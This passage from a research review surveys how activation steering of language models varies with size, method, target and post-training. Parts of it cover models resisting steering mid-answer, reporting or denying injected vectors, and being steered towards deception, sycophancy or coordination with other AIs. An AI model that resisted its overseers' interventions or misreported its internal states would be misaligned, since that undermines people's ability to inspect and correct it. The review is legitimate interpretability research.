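| Gemma 3 270M | 38.7 | Default |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.2 | Default |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.5 | Default |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.9 | Found by further search |

With default settings, the score falls steeply with size. The 12B model is an exception, but only after a search for settings that suited it. Clark argues that the decline reflects how much tuning each model received. The 1B model had more than 2,400 training runs during development, and the resulting settings often failed on larger models. This explanation is plausible and would apply to most steering studies, because researchers usually develop a method on small models, which take less compute to run.

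The 12B score also calls for caution. Results varied by roughly 5 to 7 points between random starting points, so the best of 20 similar runs would beat the average by about 11 points through luck alone. That isn't enough to explain the whole gap between 5.5 and 43.9, but the comparison is still between the best exploratory result and default results, so it can't establish that the method works equally well at every size. Ordinary activation addition scored 0 even in the 1B model, so this benchmark can't show whether that method gets harder as models grow.

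### Four methods on OLMo 2

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) report the broadest negative result in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They wanted examples of bad answers for training safety classifiers, and compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters as sources. They steered the models towards four kinds of bad answer: toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated, and unfaithful to a supplied document. For each kind, they used four methods of finding the steering vector, including CAA and the recursive feature machine from the *Science* study.

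Their setup meets several of the objections to the Llama 2 study. They added a vector at every layer, tried ten strengths, and let the models write up to 256 tokens instead of choosing a letter. A Claude model scored how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, a separate reward model scored coherence, and a third measure tracked the variety of the vocabulary. The main score is the harmonic mean of the three, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1:

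score = 3 / (1/success + 1/coherence + 1/diversity)

The harmonic mean is low if any one score is low. An answer set that scores 0.9 for success, 0.9 for coherence and 0.1 for diversity has a harmonic mean of about 0.25, whereas its ordinary average is 0.63.

The 7B model did better in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of them. The 32B model was significantly better in the other two. The 7B model also had the higher average on success alone, so the result doesn't depend on the unusual decision to count diversity. No single method can have caused the 7B model's advantage, since it did better in all but two combinations.

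This result weakens the case that larger models look resistant only because experimenters steer them at one layer or one strength. However, the *Science* study used one of the same algorithms, steered almost every layer and found the opposite trend. The targets may explain the difference. The *Science* study steered towards roles and moods that a chat model will adopt on request, while Deshpande and colleagues steered towards faults that post-training is supposed to remove.

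However, these results leave room for doubt because each comparison pools about 1,000 answers from all ten strengths, with the same ten for both models. The 32B model might steer just as well at its best strength but have a narrower useful range, as the hand-picked strengths of Davarmanesh and colleagues suggested for other model families. More of the ten strengths would then be too weak or too strong for it, which would lower its average. That would still be a disadvantage in practice, but a smaller one than steering less well at its best strength. A deeper model also receives more vectors when every layer gets one, so the same strength can add up to a larger total push.

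The sixteen combinations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all compare the same two models, OLMo 2 7B and 32B. Any difference between the models other than size would affect all sixteen comparisons. Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that their finding applies only to this pair.

### Comparisons that find no clear trend

Tests with more models tend to show a less regular pattern. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of its methods compress a prompt full of worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms or translating words, into one vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream. A task vector is a whole activation from the prompt with examples, and it replaces the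 activation in a prompt without them.

A vector succeeds if it restores the accuracy the model has when it sees five examples. After an extensive search over settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 52% of the combinations of model and task, and task vectors did so in 35%. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, number of attention heads and other design features, and found no pattern in which models failed.

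Task vectors did seem to work better in larger models, where they were steadier. They worked reasonably well in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. This differs from the Llama 2 result, but task vectors are a different kind of intervention. A task vector overwrites the activation, so there is no strength to set too low, and it elicits a skill the model already has.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites one study in which the effect of steering varied non-linearly with model size. In another study it cites, larger models were not necessarily easier to steer, and they were often easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

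Wu and colleagues, who found no significant trend in the smaller Qwen3 models, also steered five larger models towards concepts such as Paris. These are the average effects on the log-probability of the target compared with a control:

| Model | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.9 | 18.5 to 27.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.9 | 2.7 to 7.2 |
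| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.5 | 3.0 to 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.1 | 6.0 to 8.3 |

In the Qwen3 series, the 14B model scored 13.1 and the 32B model 4.9, but the drop may not be due to size. Wu and colleagues searched far fewer layers and strengths in the larger models, so they were more likely to miss the best setting. They also had to compress the larger models' weights, although a check on Qwen3 32B showed that this made little difference. They conclude only that steering still has a clear effect at these sizes, which rules out the strongest version of the claim that the effect fades as models grow. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3 32B are close in size and had the same coarse search, yet the effect in the Gemma model was more than four times as large.

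## Do larger models notice steering and recover from it?

A steering vector can push a model off its task at first, and the model can still return to the task later in the same answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance (ESR). Unlike self-repair, which happens inside a single pass through the network, ESR happens in the text, where the model writes something like "wait, that's not right" and starts again while the experimenter is still adding the vector. Of the five models they tested, only the largest did this at all often.

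### How the experiment works

The researchers used 38 prompts that ask for an explanation, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each answer, they picked an SAE direction at random and added it to the residual stream at every token the model generated. They wanted directions unrelated to the prompt, so they excluded the 100 most active in the model's normal answers to it. Where the SAE's directions had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half of the directions, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal.

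The steering has to be strong enough to derail the answer but weak enough that the model can recover. McKenzie and colleagues therefore set a separate strength for each direction, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored each one on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic. The judge counted a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly wrote that it was starting over.

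An answer shows ESR if it has at least two attempts and the last one scores higher than the first:

ESR rate = share of answers with several attempts × share of those that improve

For Llama 3.3 70B, the ESR rate is 7.4% × 51% ≈ 3.8%, from nearly 4,900 answers. The four smaller models made several attempts in at most 1.2% of answers, and their ESR rates were all below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers. The result doesn't depend on SAE directions, since vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate in the 70B model (3.6% of 278 answers).

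In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards lists of body positions. In the longer transcript on their project page, the model tells the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count how many times they feel a "zap". After starting on a sitting position, it writes "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologises and explains probability properly. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although the second still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which is about the bending of light.

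Restarts became much more common when the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The model made several attempts in 31.7% of answers, and the ESR rate rose to 14.8%. About half of the restarts did not improve the answer. The instruction had more effect on larger models, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger models may simply be more likely to produce restart phrases when told to.

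The researchers also looked for directions inside the model that contribute to the behaviour, by comparing SAE activity on answers paired with the right and wrong prompts. They selected 26 directions whose activity differed. Removing all 26 cut the share of answers with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%, while removing random directions with similar activity did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the 26 directions play some part. But about half of them were no more active on off-topic text, and one was labelled "formal acknowledgments sections", so they don't look like a dedicated detector of such text. On 20 new prompts, the number of answers showing ESR fell from 12 to between 7 and 9, depending on which directions they removed, but these counts are too small to confirm the effect.

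### Does the model notice the vector or its own text?

A model that has just written about body positions could notice the mistake by reading its own answer, without detecting anything unusual in its activations. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama 3.3 70B had written under steering. They gave each excerpt back to the same model as the start of its own response and let it continue without steering.

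The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections improved the answer. With steering throughout, the model corrected itself on the same prompts in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its corrections improved the answer. (The steered rate is below the earlier 7.4% because the researchers needed answers with long off-topic beginnings, which excluded those that restarted early.) The off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and the vector seems to make both restarting and recovering harder.

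A second control tested whether the text also explains why the model stays on topic afterwards. Once it has written a few correct sentences, those sentences could keep the answer on track. For 447 ESR episodes, the researchers compared three pieces of steered text and scored their relevance on a separate scale:

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer from the start, with no earlier text | 8.7 |
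| Continuation of an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points and the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model more strongly than an ordinary on-topic passage, or from an internal mechanism that counteracts the steering vector.

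The choice of episodes may also account for part of it. An episode counts as ESR only if the later attempt scored higher, so the third score comes from answers that had already recovered. The second comes from fresh continuations, including any that went wrong. A fairer comparison would include every restart, successful or not.

### Is the difference due to size?

McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. They tested only one model above 27 billion parameters, and they steered it at a relatively early layer, which left many more layers after the point where they added the vector.

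| Model | Layer steered | Relative depth | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 41% | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 59% | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 48% | 24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 | 62% | 10 |

The researchers chose layer 33 because ESR was clearer there, and suggest that early steering gives later layers more opportunity to correct the disturbance. They also picked the more favourable of two layers for Gemma 2 27B, but not for the other small models. The SAE for Llama 3.3 70B was also trained on layer 50, but the researchers used its directions at layer 33, while the Gemma SAEs came from base models without post-training. Steering every model at several relative depths, with vectors made the same way, would show how much of the gap remains.

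Training may also matter. Llama 3.3 70B is newer than Llama 3.1 8B and had different post-training, and the study did not include Llama 3.1 70B, which would have been a closer comparison. When the researchers trained the 8B model on invented examples of self-correction, it restarted more often as they added examples, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise.

The method also misses gradual recoveries, in which a model's answer returns to the question without any explicit remark about the change. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that looked for these recoveries, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of only 3.3 out of 10 to the answers that the judge had rated 8 or more. Both the small models and the large one may therefore recover more often than the results show.

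Even if size increases ESR, ESR would explain little of the resistance reported in larger models. Fewer than 4% of the steered answers from Llama 3.3 70B contain a successful explicit recovery. If each recovery raised an answer's score by 75 points, as in the body-positions episode, the average over all answers would rise by less than 3 points. The experiment also doesn't show whether the larger model takes stronger steering to disrupt, because the researchers adjusted the strength until each model's first attempts were about equally bad.

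McKenzie and colleagues consider their result consistent with the decline that Ali and colleagues found in Llama 2. But ESR can't explain that decline, because the experiment measured the probability of a single multiple-choice answer, so the model had no chance to correct itself later. ESR can't explain the Gemma 3 result either, because that test counted a false answer as a success even if the model later retracted it.

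### Can a model report that someone has added a vector?

A more direct way to test whether models detect steering is to ask them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected vector for a word was the activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" minus the average activation for other words. An answer counted as correct only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

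At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. In some failures, the vector affected what the model wrote, but the model didn't report it. With a vector for "ocean", one model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

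Three groups have since tested open models. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Macar, Yang and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

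| Model and condition | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, highest rates at any layer | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, highest rates at any layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.3% | – | – |
| Qwen 32B, given a text on AI introspection | 39.9% | – | 0.6 points higher |

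The rates aren't directly comparable because the groups used different steering strengths, prompts and rules for discarding incoherent answers, but the changes within one model are large. Macar and colleagues think post-training teaches assistants to deny having internal states, and that removing the refusal direction partly undoes this. In the Qwen 32B model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection in the residual stream that weakened in the last few layers, so information about an injection can be present there even when the model's output denies it. A low reporting rate is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't detect the injection.

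### What do these reports show?

A model may also say "yes" for reasons other than detecting an injection. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* describes a test of 14 open models in which adding a vector also made them more inclined to say yes to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?". The author argues that steering weakens any confident answer. Suppose a vector shrinks the log-odds of "yes" by 40%. On a factual question, they might go from −10 to −6, which would still leave the probability of "yes" at only 0.25%. On the question of whether a vector was injected, they might go from −2 to −1.2, which would raise the probability from 12% to 23%. Counting the "yes" answers would then suggest that the vector affected only the injection question.

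*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards "yes" on the injection question correlated almost perfectly with the shift on factual questions (r = 0.999). Larger models may be different. Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, and Lederman and Mahowald found that injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no" on such questions.

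Lederman and Mahowald's other controls show that the effect depends heavily on the layer. At many layers, Qwen3 235B was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. At the better layers, however, it reported its own injections more often than it made these false claims, which suggests that it detects something there.

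A model that detects steering often can't correctly identify the concept behind it. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of the vector. When the researchers stopped adding the vector before the model began its answer, detection stayed about the same, but at middle and late layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct naming therefore seems to depend partly on the vector pushing the model to write that word, which is ordinary steering.

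Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models can tell an injection from anything else unusual. In the earlier experiments, the activations were unusual only when there was an injection, so a model could answer correctly just by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often called these injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. This agrees with the ESR control, in which strange text set off a restart with no vector present.

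### Does detection improve with size?

Hahami and colleagues ran the clearest test of the effect of size. They showed the model several numbered sentences, added a vector to the tokens of one, and asked which sentence had the injected thought, so a general tendency to say yes couldn't affect the answer. The table shows the share of correct answers for three Llama models, first at each model's best layer and strength and then averaged over all the settings tried. The last column shows results for models the researchers had trained on examples of the task.

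| Model | Best setting, 5 sentences (chance 20%) | Average, 10 sentences (chance 10%) | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 20% or less | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Without training, accuracy rises with size, though the average for the 8B model is still close to chance. After training, the order reverses and the smallest model does best. The researchers used the same raw steering strengths for all three models, so the relative strength may have been lower in the larger ones. In any case, a model with 1 billion parameters is large enough to learn the task.

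Without training, other comparisons show no consistent trend with size. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, found that Llama 3 8B reported 8.1% of injections and the 70B model 1.7%, while Qwen2.5 7B reported 0.6% and the 32B model 7.9%. After training on the task, the larger model did better in both families (87% against 43% for Llama, and 96% against 86% for Qwen). In the forum post's test, the score for detection beyond the factual questions was large and positive for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but large and negative for a 32-billion-parameter one. Lindsey found the best results in the two most capable Claude models, but little relation between capability and detection among the rest. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models.

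Post-training has a clearer effect. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B at different stages of training. It reported injections with almost no false alarms only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Its size stayed the same throughout, so a difference in detection between two chat models may reflect their training rather than their size.

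### Does detecting the vector help a model resist it?

Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, before and after training them to detect injections. All five models gave the wrong answer more often after the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Before the training, Qwen2.5 7B gave the intended wrong answer in 24.2% of trials and the 32B model in 21.2%, so size made little difference here.

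These numbers probably overstate how much the training weakened the models' resistance. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the answers from the original Qwen2.5 32B were incoherent, and an incoherent answer doesn't count as the intended wrong one. The trained models stayed fluent, so more of their answers could count. The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a maths test from 82.8% to 13.0% and made Qwen2.5 32B comply with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

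The experiment therefore shows that a model can report an added vector accurately and still follow it, so a large model that is good at reporting injections isn't necessarily harder to steer. Rivera and Africa suggest that the model reports the vector but doesn't use that information to cancel its effect on the answer. In the ESR experiment, by contrast, the model didn't have to detect the vector to return to its task, because the problem was visible in the text it had written.

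### Does written reasoning give a model more chances to recover?

Unlike Llama 3.3 70B, some newer models write out long reasoning before they answer and often correct themselves as they do. Since much of ESR depends on reading off-topic text, a model that writes more before its final answer might have more chances to catch a mistake.

But the vector also has more opportunities to push the model off course. Suppose that in each passage of reasoning a derailed model has a probability r of recovering, and a model that is on topic has a probability s of drifting off again. Over a long text, the share of passages that are on topic approaches

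r / (r + s)

If r and s are both 4%, this is 50%. If s is 36% instead, it is only 10%, however long the model reasons. Longer reasoning helps only if recoveries last, and the answers in the ESR experiment were too short to show whether they do.

When the experimenter adds the vector probably also matters. If only the answer is steered, the reasoning before it can act like the on-topic passage in the second ESR control, which raised the score of the steered text that followed from 8.7 to 30.4. If the experimenter steers the reasoning too, it may go off-topic and lead the answer off-topic as well.

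There seem to be no published tests of whether larger models notice activation steering and recover from it. The closest is a text-based experiment in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025). It inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and compares its accuracy with and without the insertion. This measures recovery from a single insertion, whereas a steering vector keeps acting on every later token.

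Researchers can switch written reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models, so they could steer several sizes and ask each the same questions both ways. This would show whether reasoning helps a model recover and whether it helps larger models more. Lederman and Mahowald switched reasoning off, so their detection rates don't cover answers written with it.

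## Do the target, the method and the training matter more than size?

When Panickssery and colleagues steered the 7B and 13B Llama 2 chat models, the average effect was about 40% smaller in the 13B model. In the test of 512 concepts, Llama 3.1 70B scored from 5 points above the 8B model to 22 points below it, depending on how the researchers found the vectors. To judge whether these differences are large, we need to know how much steering varies between models of nearly the same size.

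### How much depends on the target?

Bas and Novak sorted the 50 behaviours they tested in Llama 3.1 8B into five types. They compared steering with telling the same model to play the part, and scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. The table covers four of the types.

| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
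| Misaligned behaviours | Sycophancy, deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied widely for the fifth type, style and format. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. Their method may partly explain this result. They added one vector at layer 15. In the same 8B model, attention-guided extraction with steering at nearly every layer reached 93.6% on personas such as Ada Lovelace, though on a more lenient test.

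Their ranking of the types isn't stable either. When they varied the steering strength, persona types and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and faded sooner. Only public figures did badly in both analyses.

For most behaviours, the score rose with steering strength, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell over the whole range of strengths. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, kept improving under stronger steering. Any single strength will therefore be too high for some behaviours and too low for others, even within one model.

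A target can also be more or less specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that tests the same target at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the model should sound enthusiastic at the first level, use celebratory emphasis at the second, and include the word "hooray" at the third. The benchmark covers three domains (personality, sentiment and features of language), with eight concepts at each level in each domain. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 4 for the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. The table gives averages over the three domains.

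| Method and level | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, level 1 | 3.00 | 2.69 | 2.68 |
| Difference between averages, level 3 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Trained vector, level 1 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.87 |
| Trained vector, level 3 | 1.92 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Prompting, level 1 | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Prompting, level 3 | 3.12 | 3.11 | 2.72 |

At the first level, the difference between averages (essentially CAA) does about as well as prompting. At the third, it almost never works, and Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering often failed to help even when it damaged the answer. A small part of the drop comes from the unsteered models' scores, which are already about 1 at the first level and close to 0 at the third. Under the same method, the three models' scores differ by only about 0.3 at the first level, far less than the fall of 2.5 or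 more between levels.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in smaller models. Its dataset, ASTEER, contains 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts, two ways of finding the vector and up to 45 strengths. The concepts are grouped into surface concepts, such as emojis and uppercase text, middle-level concepts, such as asking a clarifying question, and abstract concepts, such as personas and topics. A judge model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer makes sense). The researchers left out cases in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

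| Model | Source of the vector | Surface | Middle | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference between averages | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Probe | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference between averages | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Probe | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference between averages | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probe | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

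These rates are low partly because they average over all the steering strengths, including many that were too weak or too strong. Surface concepts still have the lowest rate in every row, roughly half that of the others.

A likely reason is that ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token, whereas an emoji or a particular word belongs only in certain places. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, weak steering produces a sentence with no emoji and excessive steering produces a long string of them. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Its method computes a separate strength for each activation, which brought the answers closer to the target trait in all three models tested. For some kinds of instruction, though, adjusting a single direction couldn't reproduce the effect of a prompt.

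The choice of target could account for part of the disagreement about size. The 512 concepts are mostly moods, roles and topics, whereas Ali and colleagues steered refusal, and the target in the Gemma 3 test was one specific false word. We should expect these targets to give very different results even in models of the same size.

### Do the same vectors work in every model?

An early study suggests that some behaviours are easier to steer than others in more than one model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. They steered each model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured its raw score for the target answer minus its raw score for the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to this difference against steering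 strength.

The rank correlation between the two models' slopes was 0.77, although the models differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The correlation supports this for the order of the behaviours, but it does not measure the overall level of steerability. Size could still have a large effect on that level, because the rank correlation would be 1 even if every slope were half as steep in the 14B model as in the other.

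The format of the question matters too. In many datasets, the vector worked much better when the target answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or one letter rather than the other, even though the training examples were balanced between the two. Which letter worked better differed between datasets. Since the Llama 2 results on size also come from two-choice questions, they may partly measure the model's response to letters.

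Tan and colleagues also made vectors with the standard prompt and tested them on prompts with added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer usually stayed so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.69 in the 14B model. Steering got weaker on average, particularly in the 14B model. The study tested only one model from each family, so we can't attribute the differences between the two models to size.

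The strength that works differs much more between models, even when they are almost the same size. With vectors from a probe, Fan and colleagues needed less than a twentieth of the α in Llama 3.2 3B that they needed in Qwen3 1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. In both Qwen and Gemma, they also needed about 20 times as much α for probe vectors as for vectors computed as a difference between averages. These are raw strengths, so much of the gap may come from the lengths of the vectors and of the residual streams.

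Searching for the right strength in each model takes a lot of computation, which Fan and colleagues tried to reduce. They generate a few tokens with steering, run the same tokens through the model without it, and compare the activations at several layers. A classifier uses these differences to predict whether the full answer will be understeered, successful or oversteered. For steering vectors computed as a difference between average activations, its F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was about 0.80 on concepts it was trained on and 0.72 on new ones. If the method also works in models above 3 billion parameters, it could make it practical to tune the strength separately for each model size.

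Methods other than CAA vary just as much. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors succeeded in 20% of cases with the default settings and 52% after an extensive search over settings. The right settings differed even between models of similar size. For naming capital cities, a vector built from 2 of GPT-J 6B's 448 attention heads came close to that model's best result. In Mistral 7B, the vector didn't work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

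Gemma 2 27B did especially poorly with function vectors. But when Wu and colleagues steered five large models towards concepts such as Paris, the effect was by far the largest in Gemma 2 27B. A study that used only one of these methods would have ranked the model near the top or near the bottom, depending on the method.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which adjusts the next-token probabilities by contrasting the last layer with an earlier one, rather than adding a vector. Three model families allow a comparison by size on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness. DoLa left Llama 3 unchanged at both 8B and 70B. In Llama 2, it left the 7B model's accuracy unchanged but lowered the 70B model's from 37% to 34%. In Qwen2, it lowered accuracy from 39% to 37% at 7B and from 44% to 39% at 72B. The only gains on this test were in Pythia 6.9B, from 23% to 26%, and in the first Llama 7B, from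 26% to 32%, even though Llama 2 7B, its successor of the same size, didn't improve.

The damage from steering also depends on the method. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) gives scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, for models steered towards coordination with other AIs. CAA left Llama 2 7B Chat at 0.66, but a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, reduced it to 0.49. The same kind of vector didn't lower the 13B model's score (0.59 before, 0.60 after), but size may not be the reason, because Qwen2.5 7B also lost only a point (0.68 to 0.67). The results don't show which method changed the behaviour more, and the unsteered 7B Llama model oddly outscores the 13B model.

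### Does prompting leave less for steering to add in larger models?

Larger models usually follow instructions better, so steering might add less to what a prompt can already do. *AxBench* (2025), a large benchmark of methods for controlling language models, tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and concluded that steering through activations was still far behind prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) extended the test to Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. It used a vector trained on pairs of better and worse answers, as SteerEval did for its trained vector. This method considerably narrowed the gap to prompting but didn't close it.

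The size of that gap depends on the targets and the method. AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features, and Fan and colleagues point out that many of these are very narrow, such as terms about multi-layer structures. In SteerEval, activation steering matched prompting on broad targets but fell behind on narrow ones. Xu and colleagues suggest this helps explain why prompting dominates AxBench.

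SAE steering did badly in the original benchmark, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with features selected by how they affect the output. SAE steering then came first among the activation methods at layer 31 and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that the best method beat prompting in all three models when it used vectors at every layer and a separate strength for each activation.

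*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares models of different sizes. It tests Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that quality, and picks SAE features that distinguish them. The models answered 171 MMLU questions, writing out their reasoning before each answer, with one of 14 styles as the target. A judge model scored behaviour and coherence out of 5.

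| Condition | Behaviour, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 8B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.78 | 3.09 | 4.57 | 4.95 | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 3.11 | 4.63 | 4.95 | 66.2% | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 3.57 | 2.24 | 3.89 | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 3.33 | 2.52 | 4.41 | 52.9% | 79.0% |

When steering replaced a prompt, it scored 0.46 points higher than prompting in the 70B model and 0.36 points higher in the 8B model. When steering was added to a prompt, it raised the score by 0.22 points in the 70B model and 0.88 in the 8B model. Better instruction-following doesn't explain these results well. It would leave less for steering to add if the 70B model were already doing what the prompt asked, but the prompt alone raised that model's score by only 0.02 points. The prompt also weakened steering in the 70B model,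 since the two together scored lower than steering alone.

The prompts may have had so little effect because models tend to answer academic questions in an academic style. With no instruction, both models scored about 4.9 for sounding professional and about 1 for being humorous or emotional.

The 70B model lost much less coherence than the 8B model for a similar change in behaviour. The accuracy results are harder to interpret, because Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points in the 8B model and 12.1 in the 70B model, but the losses are nearly equal in log-odds (0.73 and 0.76). Besides size, the models differ in release (Llama 3.1 for the 8B and 3.3 for the 70B), and each has its own SAE.

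The choice of style affected accuracy more than the choice of model. The 8B model's accuracy was 61.4% when it was steered to be persuasive but 24.7% when it was steered to be educational, just below the 25% it would get by guessing. Some of that loss comes from answers too garbled to mark, since a missing answer tag counts as wrong. Steering the 70B model to be motivational also cut its accuracy, to 36.3%.

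### Does post-training make a model easier to steer?

Developers often release a base model and a post-trained version with the same number of parameters, so comparing the two shows the effect of post-training at a fixed size. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) made this comparison for function vectors on twelve simple tasks, such as forming plurals or finding a word's first letter. Post-training raised the average accuracy under steering by 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. In Llama, the gain ranged from 0.05 for translation into Spanish to 0.42 for finding the first letter.

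Whether post-training makes a model easier or harder to steer depends on the method. Da Silva and colleagues also found that function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models, but task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it, worked less well.

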